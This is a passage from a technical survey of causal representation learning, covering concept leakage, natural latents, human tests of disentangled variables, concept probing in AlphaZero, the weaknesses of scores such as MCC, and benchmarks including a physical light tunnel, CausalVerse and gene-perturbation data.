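A variable with a familiar name may also carry information about something else, which researchers call concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment on dSprites in which a network learns to predict shape and size from fully labelled images of centred shapes. A classifier then receives only these two outputs and must decide whether a shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. It does better than guessing, so the "shape" and "size" variables must contain some information about position.

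They measure leakage as the advantage that the named variables $M$ give in predicting a label $Y$ that should have nothing to do with them:

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)].$$

The experimenter first sets the factors behind $Y$ by intervention. This matters in the robot scene because the robot's position normally helps to predict the ball's, and a perfect robot coordinate would help just as much. There is leakage only if the robot coordinate still predicts the ball's position after the experimenter has placed the ball at random.

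Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables have no leakage. In the dSprites experiment, the leakage probably arises because no training image had a shape near the edge. Every training image had a label, so the experiment also shows that labels don't guarantee clean concepts. An identifiability theorem would not help there either, because it constrains the learned variables only on the kinds of images in the training data.

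### Concepts as directions

Marconato and colleagues compare a machine's variables with an existing vocabulary. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, instead define concepts geometrically and try to recover only the wanted ones. They drop the assumption that the latent variables are the true causes of the data and require only that the images have some representation $z$ in which each wanted concept is a direction.

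In the simplest case, a concept is a vector $a$, and its value in an image is $\langle a, z\rangle$, a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$. Images with the same value $b$ lie on a flat slice of the space, where $\langle a, z\rangle = b$. If $a$ stands for redness, one slice holds the dark red objects and another the pale ones. A concept such as "small and dark red" combines two vectors.

The learner needs an ordinary data set and several filtered ones. To make a filtered set, someone goes through the images and keeps those that seem to have a given value of the concept. The judgement can be noisy. If $q$ is the density of the noise, the filtered images have the distribution

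$$p_C(z) \propto q\big(b - \langle a, z\rangle\big)\, p(z).$$

Dividing the filtered set's density by $p(z)$ leaves a ratio that depends on the image only through $\langle a, z\rangle$. If most red objects in the collection are small, the filtered set will contain many small objects, but the ratio at any image will still depend only on redness. This is like comparing ordinary data with interventional data, except that it requires no intervention.

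Rajendran and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied data of this kind determine each one-dimensional concept up to its scale and zero point. Recovering $n$ such concepts takes $n+2$ environments, whereas most guarantees in CRL require about as many environments as there are latent dimensions, which could be very many for photographs.

The human meaning comes from how a person filters the data. If the person who picks out red objects also favours shiny ones, the learner will recover a mixture of redness and shininess. The sum of the robot's and the ball's positions also counts as a concept under this definition if someone filters by it. Rajendran and colleagues therefore avoid assuming that causal variables are human concepts, but their method needs a person who already has the concept and can recognise examples, so it can't show an engineer a variable that the engineer hadn't thought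 to ask for.

### How many labels a name takes

Naming a coordinate should take few labels if component-wise recovery has succeeded. Suppose an engineer measures the ball's position in $k$ images. The right coordinate will put these images in the same order as the measurements, or in exactly the reverse order. A coordinate unrelated to the ball matches one of these two orders by chance with probability $2/k!$. With five images that is 1 in 60, so in the scene with three objects, where two coordinates are wrong, the chance of confusion is about 3%. With ten coordinates and seven images it is below 0.4%. The engineer needs more images if the objects' positions are correlated. If the coordinates are blends, there may be no match.

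Measurements of how many labelled examples a concept needs come from a different setting, the chess program AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the program's activations that correspond to known concepts. For simple concepts, such as the presence of a particular piece, about ten labelled positions often gave nearly the same accuracy as the full data set. They report similar results for strategic themes. They did not first separate the activations into individual variables, and one of the layers they tested has 16,384 activations.

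Ten examples can be enough to determine a direction, but checking what it means takes more than ten. Directions learned from full training sets satisfied the tests on new positions 99% of the time for pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and only 76% for the concepts that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate a position.

### Four hard cases

People might describe the location of a crane's hook in Cartesian coordinates, as 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the base, or in polar coordinates, as 5 metres away at 53 degrees north of east. If the crane swings its arm and slides the hook along it, each action changes one polar coordinate, so mechanism sparsity favours distance and angle. If the crane instead runs on east-west and north-south rails, mechanism sparsity favours the Cartesian pair. Marconato and colleagues would accept either pair as an aligned block, since the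 human concept is the hook's location. A single number can't represent the angle continuously around the full circle, because 359 degrees is next to 1 degree.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" as an example of an unnatural concept. In a simplified version, a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue from that date on, and "bleen" is the reverse. Anyone who knows the date can translate between the two vocabularies, so they contain the same information. A sparse causal graph gives some reason to prefer green. An emerald that stays green changes from grue to bleen on the chosen date, so a model that uses grue needs an extra arrow from the date. But this depends on emeralds staying green. For leaves that turn red every autumn, "the usual colour for the season" needs fewer arrows than colour does, though few people would think of it first. And if all the footage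 comes from before the date, the extra arrow makes no difference, so the data give no reason to prefer green.

**Levels of detail.** An engineer might say that the ball is left of the tree, or give its position to the millimetre. The theorems that assume an invertible mixing function recover variables that together reproduce every visible detail. Someone would have to compute "left of the tree" from them afterwards, as with contact between the robot and the ball. In a video of a flag, these variables would describe every fold in the cloth, while most people would just say the flag is waving. Identifiability at the finer level doesn't determine which coarser description people would choose, so someone still has to find it.

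Suppose two robots share a charger, and an observer judges whether the division of time is fair. Fairness has no effect on the robots' mechanics, and nobody can change it without changing the charging times, the robots' needs or the standard of judgement. We therefore have no reason to expect a causal learner to give it a coordinate. The method of Rajendran and colleagues could recover it if people picked fair cases and some representation encoded the judgement as a direction. People with different standards would pick different cases, so the method would recover different concepts. When the data are about people, fairness can become a cause, because workers who feel cheated may quit. The relevant variable is then each worker's opinion of what is fair, which may differ from one worker to another.

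### What the learner can interact with

In all four cases, the answer depends partly on what someone can change or tell apart. Joshi and colleagues generalise this using the term "affordance", which in psychology means what an environment allows someone to do. They argue that what an interpreter can discover about a network depends on the available interactions. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up doesn't reveal the difference, but using a magnet does.

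The sparse shift autoencoder, a method applied to language models, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it won't recover them separately.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask what a representation allows them to do, rather than whether it has recovered the true variables. This could make agents harder for people to understand than hoped. An agent with wheels and a camera interacts with a room differently from a person with hands, so the variables it can identify may differ from the person's even if both learn perfectly. Joshi and colleagues also warn against studying only structure that people find natural, because other structure can still affect what a network does.

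The argument doesn't make concepts arbitrary, because the interactions determine which models fit them, and an engineer can often add an interaction that separates two candidates. But it does mean that anyone who claims to have found "the" concept of sentiment should specify which variations the data contained.

### Natural latents

People understand one another easily, which would be surprising if concepts depended only on each observer's background and tools. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have narrowed down what a word could plausibly mean. They also prove that some variables are translatable between any two observers who meet certain conditions, however different the observers' minds are.

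The observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each variable must fully explain how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related, so that they are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning she could work out its value from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone.

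The temperature of a gas is a typical example. Two distant regions of the gas have nearly independent molecular motions once the temperature is known, and measuring either region gives almost the same temperature.

The theorem states that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose Alice's variable is natural. Its value is information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's.
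2. Suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so it must be a function of $X_2$ as well.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, and they usually have the same majority side. Given one batch, the uncertainty about the majority in the other averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

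This is the best argument for expecting machines to share human concepts. Suppose one camera sees the robot and the ball, another sees the ball and the tree, and the three positions are independent. The ball's position is a natural latent for the two recordings. Any engineer, infant or neural network that can explain why the recordings are related must have variables that determine where the ball is. This requires no labels or vocabulary. Wentworth and Lorell add that a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the relation, so systems with limited capacity should tend to use it.

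However, the guarantee is weaker than component-wise recovery. Two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, but the translation between them can be any invertible function, and it may be too complicated for a person to follow. For example, if both cameras see all three objects, the natural latent is the whole arrangement, and blends of the positions describe it just as well as the separate positions do. Separating the objects depends on how the observers divide the world into parts, which the theorem assumes they agree on.

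Natural latents don't always exist, either. An exact one must be computable with certainty from each part separately. If the two parts are the robot's position and the ball's position, and the ball's position equals the robot's plus Gaussian noise, only a constant can be computed with certainty from each position separately, and a constant doesn't explain their correlation.

The theorem also requires the observers to make the same predictions. That is plausible for a person and a robot watching a ball roll, but not for a system that predicts much better than people do.

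### People using learned variables

None of these arguments shows whether people can use disentangled variables. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with a task similar to the name-transfer game. Participants saw a picture, a target, and a slider for each of a model's continuous variables, and had to move the sliders until the picture matched the target. They could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds without success, or 45 seconds in the last experiment.

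The true variables were known for two data sets, dSprites and a set of curves that each combined a straight line with a wave. For each data set, 15 online participants did the task with three models: an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses images without any pressure towards disentanglement, a variational autoencoder, and a model that used the true variables. Another experiment, with 105 participants, used handwritten digits, which have no known true variables, and gave each person only one model. The table shows the average share of questions that participants completed.

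| Model | dSprites | Curves | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| Variational autoencoder trained for independent variables | – | – | 62% |
| The same, also trained to separate the digit from its style | – | – | 73% |
| True variables | 75% | 83% | – |

The gap between the autoencoder and the true variables was large and statistically clear on both data sets. The digit results may understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved no questions. This removed 58% of participants for the hardest model and 12% for an easier one.

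In smaller sessions, participants thought aloud as they worked. They moved each slider deliberately when they understood the model, but with the ordinary autoencoder, many just moved sliders and watched the score. All ten participants in the digit sessions found the model in the fourth row easier to understand than the autoencoder. Their names agreed for some of its controls, such as those for the digit and its rotation, but for another they wrote "up", "Widthish" and "paint white".

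In the variational autoencoder for dSprites, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, blending horizontal and vertical movement. One participant worked this out and could describe it, but found it confusing and had to experiment more. Perhaps, then, people can understand a blend of two familiar quantities but would not choose one.

Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test, in which people looked at example pictures and guessed whether a variable was low, medium or high. The test did not clearly distinguish the models. On the curves, participants who saw grouped examples were correct 81% of the time with the autoencoder but only 65% with the true variables. They could match pictures without understanding the variable. Some true variables were also hard to judge this way, because a rotation near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn. So whether a study finds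 that people understand a variable can depend heavily on the task.

These models had at most ten variables, and none used a sparse causal graph. The results are evidence that separated variables are easier for people to use, but not that a sparsity prior recovers them.

### Human concepts in a chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its activations contain concepts that people use, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of these functions came from the chess engine Stockfish, and the researchers wrote another 116.

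Each concept had its own probe, a simple model that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of activations. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, which makes the probe sparse but assumes nothing about causal arrows. The training sets contained about 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games.

Many concepts became predictable, often starting after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe of the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation. AlphaZero's network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many of the concepts that never became predictable concerned pawns. The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible, since the board has more pawns than any other type of piece.

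The probe's errors also suggest that Stockfish and AlphaZero divide the same knowledge differently between evaluation and search. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because a separate search examines them, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them.

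McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe measures correlation, so it may have found something that accompanies the human concept, and AlphaZero may not use it. Intervening on one chess concept at a time is sometimes impossible. For example, if the queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the possibility of capturing the queen may put the king in check. A probe can also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Still, AlphaZero developed activations related to many human concepts without human games or any prior for sparse causal structure. That fits Wentworth and Lorell's expectation that different minds in the same environment will converge, although it doesn't test their conditions.

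Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, something that one can teach to another agent to help it solve a task and that contains nothing irrelevant. Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it considered. It then looks for a sparse direction $v$ in the activations that scores the chosen line higher at every step:

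$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t,$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and a worse one.

Schut and colleagues kept a direction as a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the directions they had found. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could represent them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

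In the final test, four grandmasters each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the sample is small. With four puzzles per concept in each round, the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

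The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or definitions. Schut and colleagues could describe one concept only loosely, as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. The player who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before seeing the examples and two afterwards. With another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one.

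These results suggest that the vocabulary in Marconato and colleagues' account can grow. A variable that matches no existing concept may become one with practice, at least for an expert. But the grandmasters had spent their lives studying chess, and the filter had already removed nearly everything the search found. An engineer examining an ordinary agent would also have to deal with the kinds of variables that the filter removed.

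## Tests on systems whose true variables are known

Nobody has a list of the true variables behind AlphaZero's activations, so researchers can't check whether a learner has recovered them. A direct test needs a system whose variables someone has set or recorded. Researchers can then train a learner using only images of that system and score how closely its coordinates match the known variables.

### Scoring the match

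The most common score is the MCC:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|C_{j,\pi(j)}\big|.$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between true variable $j$ and learned coordinate $k$, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing variables with coordinates. Suppose a learner has watched the robot and the ball, and its coordinates have these correlations with the true positions:

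| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Ball | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Pairing the robot with coordinate 1 and the ball with coordinate 2 gives an average of 0.25. The opposite pairing gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80, so the MCC is 0.80. The minus sign doesn't matter, because a coordinate is allowed to decrease as the true variable increases.

A blend of the true variables can still score well. If the two positions are independent with equal variance, their sum and difference have an MCC of 0.71, and the blends $2r+b$ and $r+2b$ have an MCC of 0.89. A coordinate equal to the cube of the robot's position depends only on that position, but its correlation with the position is only 0.77 if the position is Gaussian. Replacing the values with their ranks raises the cube's correlation to 1, but the blends still score well.

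Researchers also use $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true variables explained by a predictor trained on the learned coordinates. The sum and difference have an $R^2$ of 1, because together they determine both positions. A high $R^2$ with a low MCC therefore suggests that the learner has kept the information but mixed the variables.

For causal graphs, the usual measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that must be added or removed to turn one graph into the other. A reversed arrow counts as two changes, because one arrow must be removed and another added.

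### When the scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves. They computed representations directly from known variables instead of training networks, so they knew in advance what each score should be.

Correlated variables can make a blend look like a success. If the robot's and the ball's positions have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC of $2r+b$ and $r+2b$ rises from 0.89 to 0.99, although the blends are the same. Joshi and colleagues prove that for a simple linear blend the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. This is a serious problem for CRL, where the variables influence each other and so are usually correlated. (The error can also go the other way. The MCC of the sum and difference falls from 0.71 to 0.60.)

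Missing variables can go unnoticed. When a representation contained only one of ten independent variables, the MCC was still 1 because it averaged only over the matched pairs, while $R^2$ was correctly about 0.1. But a missing variable is no loss if the recovered variables determine it. In an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so a learner needs to recover only temperature and current. $R^2$ can account for a missing variable that depends on one other, but none of the scores could account for one that depends jointly on two.

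Extra coordinates make scores too low in some cases and too high in others. If a learner represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the angle is fully recoverable, but neither coordinate matches it alone. In tests of this kind, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per variable to about 0.65 with ten. Another score, DCI, measures whether each coordinate helps predict only one variable. For linear blends, DCI rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as coordinates were added, even though every coordinate remained a blend.

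Even random numbers can score well, because with enough coordinates some will match a variable by chance. Pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues calculate that the score for noise grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples. By that formula, 4,096 activations and 400 samples would give only about 0.2, so a score of 0.83 probably requires a very small sample.

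These errors affect much of the published evidence. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on CRL and nonlinear ICA, of which 25 relied on the MCC and 9 on $R^2$. They recommend reporting the score of a random representation for comparison, and using $R^2$ when the variables are correlated. But $R^2$ can't detect blending, so neither score reliably shows whether a learner has separated correlated variables.

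### The light tunnel

Most tests of CRL use data simulated to fit the researchers' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. In their light tunnel, a lamp shines through two polarising filters towards a camera. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the filters. The learner has to recover these five latent variables from the images.

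The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)$ plus a small constant for the light that always gets through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images, as most identifiability theorems require.

Gamella and colleagues chose the causal relations among the inputs and programmed the computer to follow them, so the experiment tests only the assumptions about the mixing function. They ran one method from each of three families on the real data and on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

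The interventional method, by Buchholz and colleagues, compares ordinary images with images from interventions. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one ordinary and five with an intervention that shifted the mean of a single input. CITRIS received a sequence of images, with labels showing which input, if any, the computer had intervened on at each step. The table shows averages over five training runs.

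| Method and measure | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Interventional: structural Hamming distance | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ for each input from its own coordinates | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ for an input from another input's coordinates | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The interventional method worked fairly well on simulated images and failed on real ones, where the five runs produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues kept as many arrows in each learned graph as the true graph has, so every missing arrow came with a wrong one. A distance of 2.0 therefore means one mistaken arrow, and 7.6 means nearly four. CITRIS failed on both kinds of data.

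The third method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, is designed to recover the inputs shared by several views of the same scene. One view was the camera image. Another combined the lamp's electric current with readings from light sensors, and depended only on the three colours. The method recovered the colours as a block from these two views. Each of the remaining views was a sensor that measured one filter's angle almost directly. When the images were paired with one of these sensors, the sensor's network learned the angle but the image network did not, so the method failed to recover it. The results were similar on simulated data.

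The unsupervised methods failed to find information in the images that an ordinary network could extract with labels. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the inputs for new images with an $R^2$ of 0.976 on the data for the first and third methods and 0.914 on the CITRIS data. When trained with labels, the multiview method's own image network predicted the filter angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993.

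Gamella and colleagues attribute the interventional method's failure to noise in the mixing. The method assumes that the inputs fully determine the image. But the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in a complicated way, and the filters change the strength of the noise. Noise is a plausible explanation, but real and simulated images may differ in other ways too, so adding noise to the simulator would be a more direct test. The same noise would be a problem for the mechanism sparsity theory of Lachapelle and colleagues, which allows noise in the image but assumes that it is additive and independent of the latent variables.

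Noise can't explain the other two failures, because those methods did no better without it. Gamella and colleagues searched over many training settings, repeated the methods' original experiments to rule out bugs, and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they still couldn't determine the cause. They also found that small choices could determine whether a method worked. For example, the interventional method failed unless the noise terms in the causal model averaged zero. They conclude that the field has a reproducibility problem, made worse by a shortage of public, well-documented code.

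None of the three methods selects variables by minimising the number of arrows, so the experiment doesn't test mechanism sparsity directly.

### CausalVerse

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests a mechanism sparsity method on realistic computer-generated images. The benchmark has 24 scenes, each with between 3 and 129 latent variables, showing people indoors, physical experiments, robots handling objects, and city traffic. Most of the causal graphs come from physical laws and traffic rules, but Chen and colleagues invented the graphs for the pictures of people and state that those graphs are not meant to be realistic.

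Four unsupervised methods were first trained on still images of three physical experiments: a cylinder compressing a spring, a ball rolling up a slope, and light bending as it enters a liquid. A supervised network shows what is possible with labels.

| Method | Average MCC | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change, which uses differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
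| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first three unsupervised methods kept most of the information but did not separate the variables. Contrastive learning and the multiview method are designed only for block recovery, so a low MCC is not a failure for them. The mechanism sparsity method had the lowest MCC and also lost most of the information.

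However, that result is weak evidence for or against the theorem. Chen and colleagues didn't make the causal graphs sparse, and the theorem's guarantee comes from actions and past states, which a still image doesn't show. The network's low $R^2$ also means it was far from the perfect fit the theorem requires.

The scenes also contain variables that are determined by other variables, which most identifiability theorems rule out. In the spring scene, the cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, and the mass and the spring's stiffness determine how far the spring is compressed, so only three of the five variables can vary freely. Physics students would recognise all five as concepts, but a learner could describe the scene completely with three, and it would score lower on the MCC for leaving out the other two.

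One study tested five methods on videos of a falling object and of a robot, and all had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25. IDOL, which has a sparsity constraint and allows effects within a time step, scored highest on both, but it led the next method by only 0.025 on the falling object and 0.006 on the robot.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when assumptions fail. The sufficient change method needs more than twice as many environments as there are variables that change between them, but the spring data had only four camera views to serve as environments. The MCC clearly improved when they generated a new version with enough views. In the pictures of people, using one room instead of four reduced performance slightly, but giving the learner wrong room labels lowered $R^2$ to −6.8, which means that its predictions were far worse than always guessing the average.

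### Changing only the training objective

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* used two CausalVerse scenes to test how much the training objective matters: the robot video (57 latent variables) and the ball on the slope (7). For each scene, the researchers kept the network and the causal constraint fixed and changed only the training task.

| Training task | MCC, robot video | MCC, ball on the slope |
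|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: pick out the matching future frame or other view | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Reconstruct the input | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Predict the next frame | 0.24 | – |
| Reconstruct the clean input from a corrupted one | – | 0.57 |
| Predict one view from another | – | 0.44 |
| Sort the inputs into clusters | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Reconstruct the network's intermediate features | 0.08 | – |
| Fill in hidden parts of the input | 0.08 | 0.38 |

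The choice of task changed the MCC more than fourfold on the robot video, although the causal constraint was the same. Next-frame prediction, a natural task for a world model, did no better than reconstruction. $R^2$ was between 0.69 and 0.92 on the video, so even the best networks kept far more information about the true variables than they separated.

The constraints in the table rely on how the latent variables change over time or between views, not on a sparse graph. Another test, on images, penalised connections from latent variables to the network's image features, which encourages sparsity in the mixing function. Its MCC ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, depending on the task. Neither this test nor the one in the table included mechanism sparsity.

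Learners can succeed on simpler images. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used 10,000 rendered pictures of balls, each picture reduced to 256 black or white pixels. Four binary variables generated the pictures. Two balls on a tray affected the position of a ball on a seesaw, which affected whether a hidden ball became visible. The learned graph matched the true one exactly. This problem is much easier than learning from a robot video because there are only four variables, and each affects one area of the picture.

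### Gene perturbations

Biology offers real interventions on a large scale. Moran and Aragam explain that in a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable, weaken or activate a particular gene, and then measure gene activity in individual cells. Each targeted gene provides one environment. The latent variables are gene programs, groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together.

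*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) applied mechanism sparsity to such data. Its model, sVAE+, adapts the 2021 method of Lachapelle and colleagues. It uses that method's on/off switches, here one for each possible effect of a perturbation on a latent variable's mean, and adds a prior that keeps most of them off. With 100 perturbations, a switch's prior probability of being on averages about 1%.

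Lopez and colleagues could check the recovered variables only in simulated cells. On two real data sets, they tested how well the models transferred to perturbations left out of training, and those with the sparsity assumption clearly did better. This is evidence that sparse effects are a useful assumption about cells, but it doesn't show that each coordinate corresponds to a biological process.

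De la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, argue that the variables learned by causal representation learning (CRL) are often hard to match with known biological processes. They found only two earlier applications of CRL to Perturb-seq data, one of them sVAE+, and report the same problem in both. Their model starts from published lists of the genes involved in each process. Its first layer calculates an activity level for each process, mainly from the genes on its list, and the model builds each latent variable from a weighted sum of these levels.

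The model's latent variables are weighted sums of biological processes because the theorem behind it assumes that each intervention targets one latent variable, while disabling a gene usually affects several processes at once. Combining processes in one variable satisfies the assumption, but the variable then no longer represents a single process with a familiar name. The names that do appear come from the published lists, so the causal prior did not discover them.

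To check the result, de la Fuente and colleagues ranked the processes by how much each gene knockout changed them and measured how many of the processes containing that gene were in the top 100. They also used the model to predict the effects of disabling two genes together, for pairs it had not seen. The model did about as well as an earlier version without the biological lists. As in the spring example, good predictions don't show which variables are the true ones.

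Later studies also have no record of the true variables with which to calculate an MCC, though biologists can test a proposed gene program with further experiments. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) examines whether perturbations map consistently to particular coordinates and whether each coordinate corresponds to a coherent group of genes. These checks are useful, but a stable blend of two processes could pass the first, and biologists have to judge the second. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports better predictions for unseen perturbations and acknowledges that recovering the true variables depends on its theoretical assumptions.

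### Poor estimators and weak signals

A defender of the theorems can reply that these failures show only that the estimators are poor. The theorems assume a perfect fit, so the failure of a poorly trained network doesn't refute them. Several results support this. The light-tunnel images contained the inputs, the interventional method worked on simulated images, and changing the training task greatly changed the results on the robot video.

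But better training won't always help. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some identifiability theorems become useless when their assumptions are even slightly wrong. Some theorems, for example, assume that the mixing function is piecewise linear, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined together. Such functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including functions that scramble the variables without changing the distribution of the data. So a theorem that rules out a scrambled solution can still allow solutions arbitrarily close to it.

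Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrate this with two Gaussian variables. The true mixing function approximates a swirl, which rotates each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. An exact swirl leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the approximation changes it very little. In theory, the data still determine the variables up to linear remixing. But when the researchers started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, training moved it to a simpler one, because the data contained too little evidence for the correct solution.

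Other guarantees degrade gradually as their assumptions are violated. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the mixing function nearly preserves small distances, and the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, a learner can recover the variables with a small error. That result doesn't cover a robot that pushes a ball, because the positions of the robot and the ball are dependent. It also doesn't show how well mechanism sparsity works under small violations of its own assumptions, such as noise that varies with the scene.

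A true theorem is of little use to an engineer without a working estimator. But the reply is fair in one respect, because none of the experiments on realistic images gave mechanism sparsity the conditions it needs. The light tunnel could provide a better test. A computer sets its five inputs, so researchers could make them follow a sparse graph over time, with actions that affect different inputs in different ways, and then see whether a learner recovers the inputs from real photographs.

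## Agents and world models trained with sparse causal structure

Unlike the learners in those tests, an agent collects its own data, which includes the command it sent before each change. Several projects have used this to train world models with few causal arrows, first in games small enough to check by hand and later on robots.

### CauseOccam

Volodin (2021), in *CauseOccam*, a master's thesis at the Swiss university EPFL, trained three networks together. An encoder turns each image into a few features. A model predicts the next value of every feature, the reward and whether the game ends, with an on/off switch for every possible arrow. A third network rebuilds the image from the features. Training looks for the fewest arrows that keep three errors below chosen limits:

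$$\min \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{features}} \le c_1,\quad L_{\text{next image}} \le c_2,\quad L_{\text{rebuild}} \le c_3.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that the switch for the arrow from $j$ to $i$ is on, so the sum is the expected number of arrows. Without the limits, the encoder could output the same constants for every image, and a model with no arrows would predict them perfectly. Volodin compares this to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting darkness.

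In the simplest environment, the learner observed the five state variables directly, so the task was causal discovery, and it found the correct graph. A harder environment has five counters, shown to the learner as an image of five digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed order. Each of the five actions raises one counter by 1, and raising the lowest counter earns a reward. After about seven and a half hours of training, four features each responded to a different action, as the counters do. The fifth feature instead tracked the number of steps since the start of the game, with an $R^2$ of 0.989.

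Volodin had not expected the step counter, but the number of arrows in the graph explains it. With one feature per digit, the graph needs 24 arrows. Five of these predict the end of the game, which depends on the number of steps and therefore on the sum of all the digits. Replacing one digit with a step counter reduces the total to 19, because the counter predicts the end by itself and needs no arrow from an action, since it rises whatever the agent does. The model loses no information, because the missing digit is the step count minus the sum of the other four. The step count and the digit are both human concepts, but an engineer looking for the fifth digit would not find a feature for it.

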